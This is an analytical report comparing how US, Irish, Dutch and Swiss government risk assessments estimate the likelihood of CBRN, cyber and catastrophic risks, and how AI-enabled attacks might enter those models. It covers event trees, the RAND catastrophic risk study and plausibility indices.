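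The agencies' silence about AI may be partly due to secrecy, since they offered policymakers further information in a classified setting. If they instead expected AI to make little difference within a year, that view was defensible in March 2026 for biological attacks but much less so for hacking.

Disinformation has also become less prominent. In the 2024 edition, the agencies reported that China was experimenting with generative AI in its influence operations. The 2026 edition has no section on disinformation or foreign interference in elections, and its pages on China do not mention AI-made propaganda. The agencies discussed propaganda by Islamist groups, including short online videos meant to reach younger people, but did not mention AI in that context. The change may reflect the priorities of a new administration more than any fall in the threat. Four months after the 2026 edition, British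 officials added interference in democratic processes to their register as a new acute risk.

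## American models that compute the probability of a CBRN attack

DHS gave no probabilities in its 2024 report on AI and CBRN threats, but it had been computing the probability of CBRN attacks since 2006. Its models estimate how often terrorists would carry out such an attack and how much harm it would do. The results are classified, but reviewers and auditors have published a good deal about the method.

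### Who ordered the models, and what they produce

In April 2004 President George W. Bush issued a directive calling for an assessment of biological threats every two years. Bennett (2008), who managed the resulting programme, said in *WMD Terrorism Risk Assessment in DHS Science & Technology* that DHS delivered the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment to the White House in January 2006. A second directive, in 2007, required one integrated assessment of all CBRN threats by June 2008, with updates at least every two years.

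The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *National Preparedness* (2011) lists Department of Homeland Security (DHS) biological assessments from 2006, 2008 and 2010, chemical ones from 2008 and 2010, and integrated ones from 2008 and 2011. A radiological and nuclear assessment followed in 2011. DHS then planned to update each assessment every four years, but the next full biological one took seven. GAO's *Biodefense* (2017) reports that it came out in May 2017, after managers had told staff to address outside criticism first.

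In the 2006 edition, DHS ranked 28 biological agents (pathogens and toxins) by expected deaths and gave a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile for each. But it divided every result by an undisclosed constant so that the average risks added up to 1. Even a reader with clearance could learn that one agent was ten times as risky as another, but not whether to expect ten deaths or ten thousand. *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, part of a 2008 review by the National Academies' National Research Council, suggests that DHS may have wanted to soften some stark results. By 2017 the model covered 37 agents and more than 5 billion scenarios, and DHS estimated illnesses, deaths and economic costs for about 600,000 of them.

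DHS also calculated absolute figures. The *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), a government working draft, took yearly frequencies, deaths, injuries and economic losses for five kinds of CBRN attack from the 2011 integrated assessment, but its unclassified tables replace these figures with "See classified data sheet". One of the few figures left is an estimate that a biological attack would force 1,800 people from their homes. Researchers took that number from a 1999 tuberculosis outbreak in East Timor, not from the model.

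### How an event tree works

DHS took its method from nuclear safety, where engineers use event trees to estimate the chance that a series of failures damages a reactor. An event tree starts at a single point, the root, and splits into branches at each step. Each branch has a probability, which can depend on earlier events. *Review of BTRA Modeling* (Washburn, 2007) suggests imagining a scenario as a walk that starts at the root and takes a random branch at each point until it reaches a consequence.

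The 2006 tree had 17 steps in six phases:

1. **Choices.** Terrorists start an attack, at a rate that experts estimate, and choose a target, an agent and a way to release it.
2. **Acquisition.** They try to obtain the agent, and the authorities may stop them.
3. **Production.** They try to make enough of it, and the authorities may stop them here too.
4. **Transport and storage.** They move the weapon, with another chance of being caught.
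5. **Attack.** They release the agent unless someone intervenes at the last moment, and they may go on to attack again.
6. **Response.** The authorities detect the release, quickly or slowly, and treat the victims.

A separate model then estimates the deaths. The probability of a scenario is the product of the probabilities along its path:

P(scenario) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the probability of that step given the earlier ones. Analysts calculate the risk from an agent by multiplying each scenario's probability by its expected deaths and adding up the results.

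Experts, many of them from the intelligence agencies, supplied the probabilities. In 2006 they gave a range for each probability instead of a single number. The computer drew a value from every range, solved the tree, and repeated this 500 times to produce the spread of results around each average. The largest tree for a single agent contained 192,928 scenarios.

The attack probabilities these models produce are only consistent combinations of thousands of expert judgements. Too few attacks have occurred to check the results against. Bennett's slides list "We cannot accurately estimate probabilities" among the potential criticisms of the method.

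### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 10% chance in a given year that a group attempts a certain kind of attack. An attempt has a 20% chance of producing a working weapon, and the police then have a 50% chance of stopping the group. If the attack goes ahead, there is a 75% chance of a quick response, which limits deaths to 200. If the response is slow, 1,000 people die.

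| Path | Calculation | Chance per year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| The weapon doesn't work | 10% × 80% | 8% | 0 |
| The weapon works, but the police stop the group | 10% × 20% × 50% | 1% | 0 |
| Attack with a quick response | 10% × 20% × 50% × 75% | 0.75% | 200 |
| Attack with a slow response | 10% × 20% × 50% × 25% | 0.25% | 1,000 |

The last two rows add up to a 1% chance of an attack each year. The expected number of deaths is 0.75% × 200 plus 0.25% × 1,000, or 4 a year. Suppose AI changes some of the factors.

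| Change | Chance of an attack per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 4 |
| Chance of a working weapon rises from 20% to 40% | 2% | 8 |
| Chance of an attempt also rises from 10% to 20% | 4% | 16 |
| Chance that the police stop the group also rises from 50% to 75% | 2% | 8 |

Doubling one factor in an event tree doubles the total, and doubling two quadruples it. The tree can therefore combine the uplift at separate stages, unlike the NCSC's table for hackers.

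Errors in the estimates multiply in the same way. If the chances of an attempt, a working weapon and escaping the police could each be half or double its estimate, the chance of an attack could be anywhere from 0.125% to 8% a year. Over two years, that range would cover three of the five likelihood scores in the British register.

### Why a thinking attacker is not a random event

The National Research Council's committee agreed in 2008 that the country needed such an assessment, but recommended against using this one for decisions until DHS had corrected it. Its main objection was that terrorists' deliberate decisions were, in the National Academies' words, "modeled as random events". Unlike an earthquake, a terrorist can look for a weaker target when defences improve.

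Suppose terrorists can choose between two methods. Experts expect 80% of them to pick method A, which works 10% of the time, and 20% to pick method B, which works 5% of the time. An attempt then has a 9% chance of success. If new defences cut A's success rate to 2% and the event tree keeps the same 80/20 split, the overall chance it gives falls to 2.6%. But terrorists who notice the defences would all switch to B, so the real chance would be 5%. Officials would think the defences had removed 71% of the risk when they had removed 44%.

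The committee therefore wrote that the probability of an attacker's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input", and the National Academies described three ways to do this:

- a decision model, in which the attacker picks whichever option best serves his aims
- a three-step model, in which the government invests in defences, the attacker sees them and responds, and the government reacts to the attack with what it has bought
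- a model from game theory, which also lets the consequences of each choice vary at random.

DHS (2008) disputed this in its reply to a draft of the review. Officials said that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when they gave their probabilities. They argued that the alternatives assumed an attacker who always knows which choice will do the most harm, although even the US government could not always predict that after a decade of modelling. They said that terrorists' beliefs about what will happen are what matter, and that nobody had data on those beliefs. DHS had also polled leading risk experts and concluded that event trees were at worst a debatable choice for terrorism. A simpler scoring method had confirmed 75% to 80% of the model's rankings.

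DHS was right that an all-knowing attacker is unrealistic, and an analyst can take a terrorist's cunning into account when estimating a probability. But that estimate reflects the defences and tools that existed when the analyst made it. If either changes, the analyst has to make a new estimate for every branch affected. The committee's objection is therefore strongest when officials use the tree to compare defences, which is largely what the White House wanted it for. In 2010 another National Academies committee reached a related conclusion, that simply multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequences is not an adequate way to calculate the risk of terrorism.

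The 2008 review also found mathematical mistakes, a model of disease spread that needed data nobody had, and software so cumbersome that it needed support from its developers. DHS admitted to one mistake, which it said had not affected the results. The committee advised against extending the method to chemical and radiological attacks, but DHS issued chemical and integrated assessments the same year. In *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, DHS publicly promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated" recommendations.

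By 2017, DHS had reported acting on 12 of the 13 recommendations. It had added models of attackers' decisions, which analysts could use to explore how different aims and abilities affect the choice of target. DHS rejected the recommendation to ask experts for single probabilities instead of ranges because it wanted to record how confident they were. The committee had argued that single probabilities would save a great deal of work without changing the results. GAO did not check whether the changes had solved the problems. The new edition relied on survey responses from 15 experts, and officials at the DHS laboratory that studies biological threats wanted more experts to take part.

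### How little DHS used the results

DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 CBRN risk assessments since 2004, according to GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012). GAO examined whether DHS's 12 plans for responding to CBRN attacks had drawn on these assessments. Two had done so directly. Officials said the assessments had served as background for another seven, but couldn't document it. The other three had not used them, and for two of those, officials said they had not known the assessments existed.

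The auditors also examined seven capabilities for detecting or responding to attacks. DHS had used the assessments directly for only one, a network of biological detectors, to confirm that the detectors could generally pick up the most dangerous agents. Officials said the assessments had partly informed five others, but they could document this for only two.

GAO recommended that DHS write rules on when to consult the assessments. DHS agreed, but in 2016 it put the work on hold indefinitely while it developed new tools, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. DHS had identified 102 of its own programmes that could affect the risk of CBRN terrorism, and was trying to estimate how much each could reduce that risk. Its 2024 recommendations on AI lacked this kind of ranking.

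Scientists made better use of the model. By 2017 the DHS laboratory was choosing much of its research by identifying poorly known facts that strongly affected the results. The Environmental Protection Agency also used the assessment to plan for attacks on water systems. Still, a probability can't be expected to improve decisions by itself, since some planners at DHS had never heard of the department's own figures.

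### Where AI would enter the model

AI could change the numbers in almost every phase of the tree. More groups might attempt an attack, and they might choose methods they would once have thought too difficult. A group might be more likely to produce a working weapon, or it might need fewer accomplices and so be harder to catch. In the response phase, AI might help authorities detect an outbreak sooner, which would reduce deaths.

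The simplest way to measure uplift would be to run the model twice, once with experts' probabilities for attackers with AI and once with their probabilities for attackers without it. The ratio of the two results would be more reliable than either result. In the worked example, doubling the chance of a working weapon doubles the risk whether the chance of an attempt is 10% or 0.1%, so analysts could estimate this effect of AI without knowing how many terrorists want to attack. They would still need good evidence on how much AI improves the chance of success.

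Attackers' choices would cause problems here too. Suppose AI raises the success rate of method B from 5% to 20%, while method A stays at 10%. If analysts still assume that only 20% of terrorists choose B, the overall chance of success rises from 9% to 12%. But if all terrorists switch to B because they realise it now works better, the chance rises to 20%. A model that holds choices fixed would therefore miss most of the increase. AI also weakens the department's 2008 reply, which relied partly on terrorists having no sophisticated way to predict the consequences of an attack. A capable AI model might help them compare their options.

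Analysts can adjust probabilities in an existing tree fairly easily, but a new kind of attack needs new branches. Bennett acknowledged in 2008 that the method "may miss the 'creative' new threat". If AI helped someone design an agent that was not among the 37 in the 2017 model, the total would exclude its risk until DHS added the agent. The National Research Council had asked for a quick way to assess unfamiliar threats, and DHS said in 2017 that it had developed tools for this.

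DHS does not appear to have said publicly that it has added AI to any of these models. GAO's description of the 2017 edition doesn't mention AI. In 2024 the department promised to build AI into its risk assessments but did not name the models, and it isn't publicly clear whether DHS still runs them. If officials still rely on the 2017 edition, they are using probabilities that experts supplied more than five years before ChatGPT came out.

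## The catastrophic risk assessment that Congress ordered

DHS keeps its probabilities of CBRN attacks classified, but it has commissioned a public study of larger disasters. Congress ordered the assessment in 2022, and the research organisation RAND wrote it. The study covers six hazards, and its summary gives likelihoods for several of them but none for AI. Secrecy can't explain the omission, because RAND worked from unclassified literature.

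### What the Act requires

The law began in June 2022 as a Senate bill, the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (U.S. Senate, 2022). Senators proposed adding it to the annual defence bill that October (Congressional Record, 2022), and it became law in December as part of that year's defence act.

The U.S. Code defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk as one that could lead to human extinction. Its examples of threats are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies. The list doesn't mention AI, but RAND's researchers took the last item to mean AI and synthetic biology. They moved synthetic biology into their chapter on pandemics.

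The Secretary of Homeland Security, working with FEMA and many other agencies, must send Congress a report that includes:

- "expert estimates" of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences given separately
- estimates for the most worrying individual threats, "where reasonably feasible and credible"
- a forecast, in words and numbers, of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over ten years
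- an explanation of what limits the assessment.

Congress asked for estimates of the individual threats "where reasonably feasible and credible", but it didn't attach that qualification to the cumulative estimate. RAND's researchers listed the individual estimates among their tasks but not the cumulative one, and their summary doesn't give a cumulative estimate. It says only that global catastrophic risk has been increasing and will probably keep increasing over the next decade. To produce a 30-year total, they would have had to assume some value for the risk from AI, even if they never published it separately.

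### How the researchers assessed six hazards

Willis, Narayanan and colleagues wrote *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) at a centre that RAND runs for DHS, and its findings are not necessarily the department's official view. The team summarised published research and did not survey experts themselves. For each hazard, they asked what causes it, what harm it could do, how good the evidence is, how the risk might change over the next decade and what could reduce it. They estimated likelihood "where feasible".

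The assessment covers four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities such as good health. Among other measures, it uses a definition of catastrophe that starts at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. A nerve agent attack that killed 5,000 people would be catastrophic on the British register's scale but far too small for this assessment.

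The table gives the study's main likelihoods. The 30-year column is a conversion that assumes the risk is the same every year.

| Hazard | Likelihood in the study | Chance over 30 years | Evidence, as the study describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Every 100 years (could destroy a city); every 100,000 (a country); every 10 million (global damage) | 26%; 0.03%; 0.0003% | Geological record and observations by telescope |
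| Supervolcanoes | Every 15,000 years | 0.2% | Clear that eruptions happen; gaps on when, where and global effects |
| Climate change | Over 90% for warming above 2°C this century; under 1% for above 4°C | Can't be converted, because warming builds up | Strong for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades |
| Nuclear war | Negligible to over 80% this century | Near zero to about 40% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
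| Pandemics | 1% a year for influenza that kills about 6 million or more; no figure for a deliberate pandemic | 26%; none | Strong that natural pandemics will become more frequent; little on accidents and engineered pathogens |
| AI | None ("deeply uncertain") | None | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. The climate figures are probabilities of reaching a given temperature, and the researchers doubted that even 4°C or 5°C would clearly amount to a global catastrophe. The range for nuclear war comes from estimates published by others and covers almost every possible value.

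### AI as a hazard and as an amplifier

The researchers described two ways AI could contribute to a catastrophe. It could amplify other hazards, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It could also do harm more directly, by destabilising governments, economies and critical infrastructure, or by leaving humans without control over their own future. The researchers plotted AI's effects on existing risks separately from "unaligned artificial general intelligence" in their chart of evidence and geographic reach. The term means a broadly capable system whose goals conflict with human ones.

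Misuse could contribute in both ways. A group that used AI to design a pathogen would amplify the risk of a pandemic, while one that used it to shut down power grids would attack infrastructure directly. But the study's single AI entry in the summary doesn't separate deliberate attacks from accidents, so a reader can't tell which worried the researchers more.

The choice of six hazards also affects where misuse appears. Cyber attacks, which take up much of the British register, aren't on the list, so a very large attack would have to be covered under AI. The chapter on nuclear war excludes terrorism on the grounds that terrorists could not get enough weapons to cause the effects it describes. An attack by a small group that built one nuclear device with AI's help would therefore not count as nuclear war.

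Willis and colleagues wrote that the likelihood of a catastrophe enabled by AI depends on many factors, including how people choose to use AI and make it safe. They thought the risk was probably rising but could not say by how much. Some of the harm could build up slowly, for example as companies and governments put AI into critical infrastructure. British officials made a similar judgement when they classed AI as a chronic risk.

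The study suggests several ways to prevent harm from AI, such as human oversight of high-risk decisions, monitoring after release, and the ability to withdraw a system that goes wrong. But its entry for response and recovery is "not applicable", on the grounds that the possible pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. This seems too pessimistic given Britain's plans for incidents involving AI agents. If AI-enabled hackers cut off a country's electricity, people would need water, heat and medical care, as they would after any other long power cut.

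### Engineered pathogens, and the danger of counting them twice

The pandemic chapter contains the study's most detailed discussion of a deliberate attack. Like DHS's event trees, it breaks the attack into steps, from obtaining a pathogen to releasing it, but it does not assign probabilities to the steps.

The researchers expected biotechnology to keep getting cheaper and easier to use, and thought AI could help attackers with planning. But they stressed that moving from a computer to a physical weapon requires different skills. They cited *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2023), in which Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND examined what language models could contribute to a biological attack. One model offered advice but misunderstood important parts of the task, including how to develop a weapon. That was a fair reason to be cautious about AI's effect at the time,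 but it is weak evidence about 2026 models.

Even a working weapon might not start a pandemic. Each infected person would have to infect more than one other person on average, and a pathogen can change unpredictably as it spreads. Scientists also don't yet understand viruses' genes well enough to reliably predict how the viruses will behave. Willis and colleagues expected AI and experiments to improve that understanding, and thought that many, if not most, of the remaining technical obstacles would probably be overcome within about 30 years.

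The researchers concluded that a deliberate pandemic was unlikely to become a greater risk than a natural one within the next decade, but that the two risks could become roughly equal later in the century. A chart plots natural, deliberate and accidental pandemics as three lines against an axis labelled "risk", which has no units. The researchers said the lines were comparisons of perceived risk and not predictions. They therefore ranked deliberate pandemics against natural ones without estimating the probability of either.

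An engineered pandemic planned with AI belongs in two of the six assessments, since it is both a severe pandemic and an example of AI amplifying one. This overlap becomes a problem once the entries have numbers. Suppose experts put the 30-year chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic at 2% without AI and 3% with it. The pandemic entry would be 3%, and the AI entry would count the additional 1% again. Adding the two to get the cumulative risk that Congress wanted would give 4% instead of 3%. The researchers recognised that the hazards interact, but a total would also need a rule about where to count the overlap.

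### Why asteroids get a number and AI doesn't

Scientists have used craters and telescope observations to estimate how often objects of different sizes hit the Earth, with an uncertainty of about a factor of two. They can also calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. Astronomers have found most of the asteroids over 1 km across that could hit the Earth, and none of them threatens it for at least a century. The chance of a large impact in the next 30 years is therefore probably lower than the long-run average in the table.

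Physics also connects an asteroid's size to the damage it would do. In one of the study's hypothetical scenarios, an asteroid 60 to 80 metres across arrives near a medium-sized American city and releases about as much energy as an 11-megaton nuclear explosion. Modellers can use that energy to estimate how many people the blast and heat would affect. The estimate is a probability distribution because the asteroid's exact size, composition and point of impact are uncertain.

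The frequency of supereruptions is harder to estimate because none has occurred in recorded history. Geologists have to date old deposits, many of which have eroded or lie buried. The study's sources put the average gap between supereruptions anywhere from 14,300 to 714,000 years. Later estimates are generally shorter because scientists have improved their corrections for missing deposits. The latest estimate from rocks is similar to one based on volcanic sulphur in polar ice, and the agreement between these independent records is good reason to trust the estimate's rough size.

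AI has no comparable record of past catastrophes, and no established formula converts a model's abilities into expected deaths. Tests of what models can do, such as AISI's simulated network, don't fill this gap. Unlike the average frequency of eruptions, the risk from AI also depends on people's choices. If developers strengthen their safeguards, an estimate of misuse may be out of date within months.

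Some of these differences could narrow. Analysts might one day use records of smaller AI-enabled attacks and near misses to estimate how often larger ones will occur, much as astronomers compare asteroids of different sizes. But attackers' tools and targets would change while the records accumulated, so these estimates would be much less reliable than the astronomers'.

### Whether the researchers were too cautious

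Willis and colleagues gave two main reasons for not centring the study on probabilities. Several of the hazards had too little evidence, and formal methods of collecting expert judgements would probably "fall short" for very new or poorly understood ones. The hazards also arise from such different processes that comparing them by probability would hide more than it revealed. The team preferred to describe how each catastrophe might unfold, which shows where someone could intervene.

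The estimates they quoted for engineered pathogens support their caution. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over a century. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the yearly risk of extinction from biological warfare at 0.00005%, or about 1 in 20,000 over a century. Ord's figure is nearly 700 times higher, so a minister who saw only one of them could easily be misled. Part of the difference arises because Ord also counted disasters from which civilisation never recovers. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warned that their historical data did not account for new technology.

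An estimate for "AI" would be even harder to interpret, because the category includes terrorism, accidents, slow social decline and loss of human control. Two experts who both said 5% might have different events in mind. The researchers would have needed to ask a narrower question, such as how likely it is that an attack carried out with essential help from AI will kill at least 10 million people within 30 years.

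The assessment was less strict about other hazards than about AI. Its climate chapter reports that experts put the chance of the Amazon rainforest collapsing by 2100 at 5% to 95% under moderate warming. It also estimates that the long-term effects of a supereruption would kill hundreds of millions to billions of people. It rates its confidence in that estimate as low and acknowledges that most available numbers are speculative, giving a news website quoting a scientist as an example. It could have published ranges for AI with a similar warning, especially since surveys of experts already give figures.

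They also argued that the true probability of an event such as nuclear war can't be known. This is correct, but an expert's estimate is still useful as a summary of what the expert believes on the available evidence, and the range of estimates shows how much experts disagree. The researchers warned that low confidence in an estimate does not mean that the event is improbable. Readers are more likely to make that mistake about AI when there is no estimate at all.

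A comparison would have been easier to defend than a precise probability. The researchers could have asked a varied group of experts whether a catastrophic AI-enabled attack was more or less likely than a supereruption, which has about a 1 in 500 chance of happening over 30 years. If even the sceptics had said "more", Congress would have learned something important without anyone having to choose between 1% and 10%. If the experts had split, their reasons for disagreeing would have been a good guide to what to research next.

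On balance, the researchers were right not to give a single figure for AI risk in 2024. They had less reason to leave out a range, and the least reason to leave out the cumulative estimate, which Congress had specifically requested.

### After the study

The first report to Congress was due by 23 December 2023, but RAND's researchers were still writing in early 2024. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, wrote in mid-November that DHS had published the study two weeks earlier, which means it came out about ten months late.

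The Act also requires DHS and FEMA to add a strategy for catastrophic incidents to each of the federal government's joint emergency plans. The strategy must explain how the government would meet people's basic needs, work with states and charities, and cope if several levels of critical infrastructure were out of action for a long time. DHS and FEMA must also test the strategy in a national exercise.

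As of May 2026, the U.S. Code still required the assessment, but only every ten years, so the next report is due in December 2033. Although that interval suits supervolcanoes, whose risk the researchers expected to stay the same over the next decade, it is much too long for AI, because the 2023 research on language models that the study cited is already out of date.

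## National risk assessments in other countries

Ireland published its second assessment of cyber risk in 2025, three years after finishing the first, and Switzerland revises its national risk analysis every five years. Attackers can use much the same AI models against any of these countries, so differences in how officials score the harm mostly reflect choices of method. Ireland assigns percentages to attacks, which Switzerland chooses not to do. The Netherlands has an older scored analysis and a separate analysis of AI.

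### Ireland

Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, which shares its name with its British counterpart, published the *2025 National Cyber Risk Assessment* (2025). The assessment covers only cyber risks to critical sectors such as energy, health and water. Like the British register, it uses reasonable worst-case scenarios and expresses likelihood as a percentage chance, but its scale is very different. The last column of this table shows the score that the same percentage would get in the British register, ignoring any difference in the period covered.

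| Irish phrase | Chance | British likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| Highly unlikely | under 20% | 1 to 4 |
| Unlikely | 20–35% | 4 or 5 |
| Real possibility | 36–55% | 5 |
| Likely or probable | 56–75% | 5 |
| Highly likely | 76–90% | 5 |
| Almost certain | over 90% | 5 |

If AI raised the chance of an attack from 30% to 60%, the Irish rating would go up two bands but the British score would stay at 5. If AI raised the chance from 0.1% to 10%, the British score would go up three steps but the Irish rating would still be "highly unlikely". The Irish scale therefore suits fairly common attacks but would track a rare catastrophe poorly.

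The Irish percentages are hard to use without knowing what period they cover. Irish analysts define likelihood as the chance of the scenario occurring "in the assessment timescale", but their method annex doesn't give its length. In 2025 they moved the water sector from "unlikely" to "real possibility" (36–55%). If the timescale is three years, the gap between the two Irish assessments, this range works out at about 14–23% a year. The British entry for a cyber attack on a water company works out at 2.5–13% a year. If the Irish timescale is one year, the difference between the two countries' figures is much larger.

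The two countries may also be scoring different events. In the pages on each sector, the Irish likelihood rating is for "a successful cyberattack", with no mention of the worst case. Four of the seven sectors are rated "real possibility", digital services "likely or probable" and public administration "highly likely". Those would be remarkably high chances for worst-case scenarios, so the analysts may have had milder attacks in mind. Ireland has had at least one such attack, in November 2023, when a state-aligned group broke into Israeli-made control equipment at a private water scheme and up to 160 households lost water for up to two days.

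The Irish impact scale runs from 0 to 100% and has three bands, "low", "moderate" and "significant", which the analysts define by how badly services are affected. The scale has no figures for deaths or costs.

AI shares a chapter on "evolving technology" with quantum computing. The analysts wrote that AI is creating a divide between organisations that can keep up with it and those that can't, with a "realistic possibility" of a significant effect on the vulnerability of critical systems by 2027. They probably borrowed this from the British NCSC's judgement of May 2025, which is very similar and is also about vulnerability rather than attacks. The nearest term on the Irish scale is "real possibility" (36–55%), which is close to the British range for "realistic possibility" (40% to just under 50%).

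AI has no score of its own, and none of the explanations for the sector scores mentions it. The closest is for banking, where the analysts noted that attackers now face a lower barrier to entry and raised the likelihood slightly, within the same band. For water, they cited attacks on equipment from particular countries. The explanations don't show whether the analysts thought AI had made any sector's risk worse.

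The chapter also combines attacks on AI systems with AI-enabled misuse. Its three Irish scenarios are attacks on AI systems, in which someone corrupts the data behind an AI traffic system, manipulates AI-controlled sensors at a water treatment plant, or tricks a public body's AI model into disclosing sensitive information. Its examples of AI-enabled misuse come from abroad. Criminals used AI tools to build copies of Brazilian government websites, and a state-aligned group used AI to help its members get remote jobs under false identities, reportedly at more than 320 companies in a year. The two dangers need different defences. A water company can avoid attacks on AI-controlled sensors by not installing them, but hackers could still use AI against its other equipment.

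### The Netherlands

The main Dutch assessment is the *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid*, or government-wide national security risk analysis. It underlies a security strategy that began in 2023. Analysts compared threats on a diagram of likelihood and impact and sorted them into ten themes, which include cyber threats, terrorism and threats to vital infrastructure, but not AI.

In June 2026 the Dutch government's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026) confirmed that the analysis and the strategy based on it remain the framework for the whole government, so officials are still using a diagram that is more than three years old. The *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2024* (2024) revisited the analysis theme by theme and reported, for example, that climate change was still accelerating and that its effects could be larger than analysts had thought. A similar update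 could in principle record how AI has changed the cyber theme.

In December 2024, the Dutch general intelligence service (AIVD), military intelligence service (MIVD) and national coordinator for counterterrorism and security (NCTV) also published a separate document on AI, *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie*. The title, roughly "Strengthened threats in a world full of artificial intelligence", suggests that they saw AI mainly as something that makes existing threats worse. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science led Britain's nearest equivalent, the Chronic Risks Analysis, but intelligence services should be better placed to know what hostile groups are doing with AI.

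The Dutch analysis is organised around six national security interests, according to the covering letter, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2024). Hackers' use of language models comes under territorial security, next to warfare, and dependence on large technology companies comes under economic security. This structure makes it easier to see what AI could do to the economy but harder to rescore an attack, because a single attack can harm several interests. The section on physical security, where a biological attack would most naturally belong, is only about a page long.

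### Switzerland

Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection (FOCP in English, BABS in German) published its latest national risk analysis in February 2026, with contributions from 265 experts. It covers 44 hazards, from hail to armed conflict, but AI is not one of them.

For hazards without an attacker, the experts estimate how often the scenario occurs. They expect a severe pandemic about once in 30 years, or a chance of about 15% over five years, which is within the British register's band of 5–25%. Attacks can't be compared this way because the Swiss don't estimate how often they occur. FOCP's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026) explains that attackers are unpredictable and react to changes in security, that the threat changes quickly, and that there are too few past cases for statistics.

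Instead, the experts rate how plausible an attack is on an index from 1 ("hardly plausible") to 5 ("highly plausible"). The index is the average of two ratings:

- intent and ability, based on intelligence about possible attackers and on similar attacks anywhere in the world
- feasibility, which covers technical needs, such as knowledge and equipment, and operational ones, such as people, money and training.

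For most attacks, only the Federal Intelligence Service may judge the intelligence. For cyber attacks, the Swiss cyber security centre does so.

British officials start from similar inputs and turn them into a percentage. FOCP names Britain and Singapore as other users of indicators, but the Swiss chose to stop at an index. This avoids making a weak guess look like a measurement, but it has a serious drawback. The Swiss have to plot attacks and other hazards on separate charts, and FOCP warns that readers can't compare the frequencies on one with the plausibilities on the other. A minister therefore can't use the charts to decide whether a nerve agent attack is more likely than an earthquake.

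AI would affect the index mainly by raising feasibility, since a good model can replace some of the knowledge and training an attacker needs. Suppose experts rate an attack 2 for intent and 2 for feasibility, which gives an index of 2. If AI raises feasibility to 3, the index becomes 2.5, which is still "somewhat plausible". If AI raises feasibility to 4, the index becomes 3, or "quite plausible". Unlike a single percentage, the separate ratings would show where AI had made a difference. But nobody can say whether a rise from 2 to 3 means the attack has become 10% more likely or ten times more likely.

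BABS itself seems to overlook this in *Cyberangriff* (2026), its file on cyber attacks, which defines the risk as plausibility multiplied by damage. That calculation makes sense for a probability, but the plausibility index only ranks attacks, so an attack rated 4 isn't necessarily twice as likely as one rated 2.

### The Swiss cyber attack

The cyber file mentions AI once, in a list of factors that can influence an attack. It cites AI and quantum computing as examples of new technical possibilities against which adequate defences may not yet exist.

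The file outlines attacks at three levels of intensity, but the experts score only the middle one. In that scenario, a foreign organisation or state attacks media companies, then the federal government, then the financial sector, over about five months. The stock exchange closes for two days, and about 4 million people have trouble with cash and online payments for three days. BABS estimates no deaths, about 870 million francs in direct damage and response costs, and about 1.7 billion francs in lost economic output. It shows the scenario's plausibility only as a point on a chart.

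At the extreme level, the attackers use a new or improved method, and defenders need weeks to develop countermeasures or can't do so in time. The attack disrupts energy, telecommunications and transport. The AI risks described in the file are much closer to this scenario than to the middle one, in which defenders can develop countermeasures within days. If AI mainly makes extreme attacks more likely, the published score could stay the same.

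The file estimates the damage from the cyber attack but not its frequency. BABS's main report, *Bericht zur nationalen Risikoanalyse* (2026), puts the expected damage from power cuts at about 260 million francs a year. The two economic figures for the cyber attack add up to 2.57 billion francs, so it would have to happen about once in ten years to match that. The true break-even frequency is somewhat lower, because the Swiss method also puts a price on interrupted services. An official could therefore ask experts whether AI will make such an attack more frequent than once a decade, which is easier to answer than what its exact probability is.

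Putting a price on damage also helps distinguish between the most severe risks. The Swiss method values a death at 7.4 million francs, so 2,000 deaths cost about 15 billion francs and 200,000 cost about 1.5 trillion. Britain gives both tolls its top score for deaths. The Swiss charts would show at least part of the difference, but if experts chose a damage class instead of an exact figure, any toll above 10,000 would count as 17,000.

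### Separate attacks, but no separate effect of AI

The Swiss analysis has seven scenarios for attacks with chemical, biological or radioactive materials. They include smallpox at a travel fair, anthrax in the post, sarin in an airport and a "dirty bomb" that scatters radioactive material outside a station. In another, attackers poison about 200 people at a congress with ricin, and 3–5% of them (six to ten people) die. In the smallpox scenario, the disease spreads beyond the first victims, but new cases stop within 90 days. An engineered virus that caused a pandemic would be far outside the range of these scenarios.

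Even so, readers can see each attack's position on the chart. The main report, for instance, rates the toxin attack as clearly more plausible than armed conflict. If AI made biological attacks easier but had little effect on radioactive ones, the Swiss could show this by moving only the points for biological attacks. British officials combine such attacks by scale and publish an average.

AI appears in the main report as part of a long-term trend. BABS writes that the combination of AI, robotics and biotechnology creates opportunities and considerable risks, and cites coordinated cyber attacks on energy suppliers as one danger of a more connected grid. The analysis also draws on *Trend Analysis Civil Protection 2035* (Kamberaj, Aebi and Hauri, 2024), an ETH Zurich study that treats "Big Data and Artificial Intelligence" as a separate trend.

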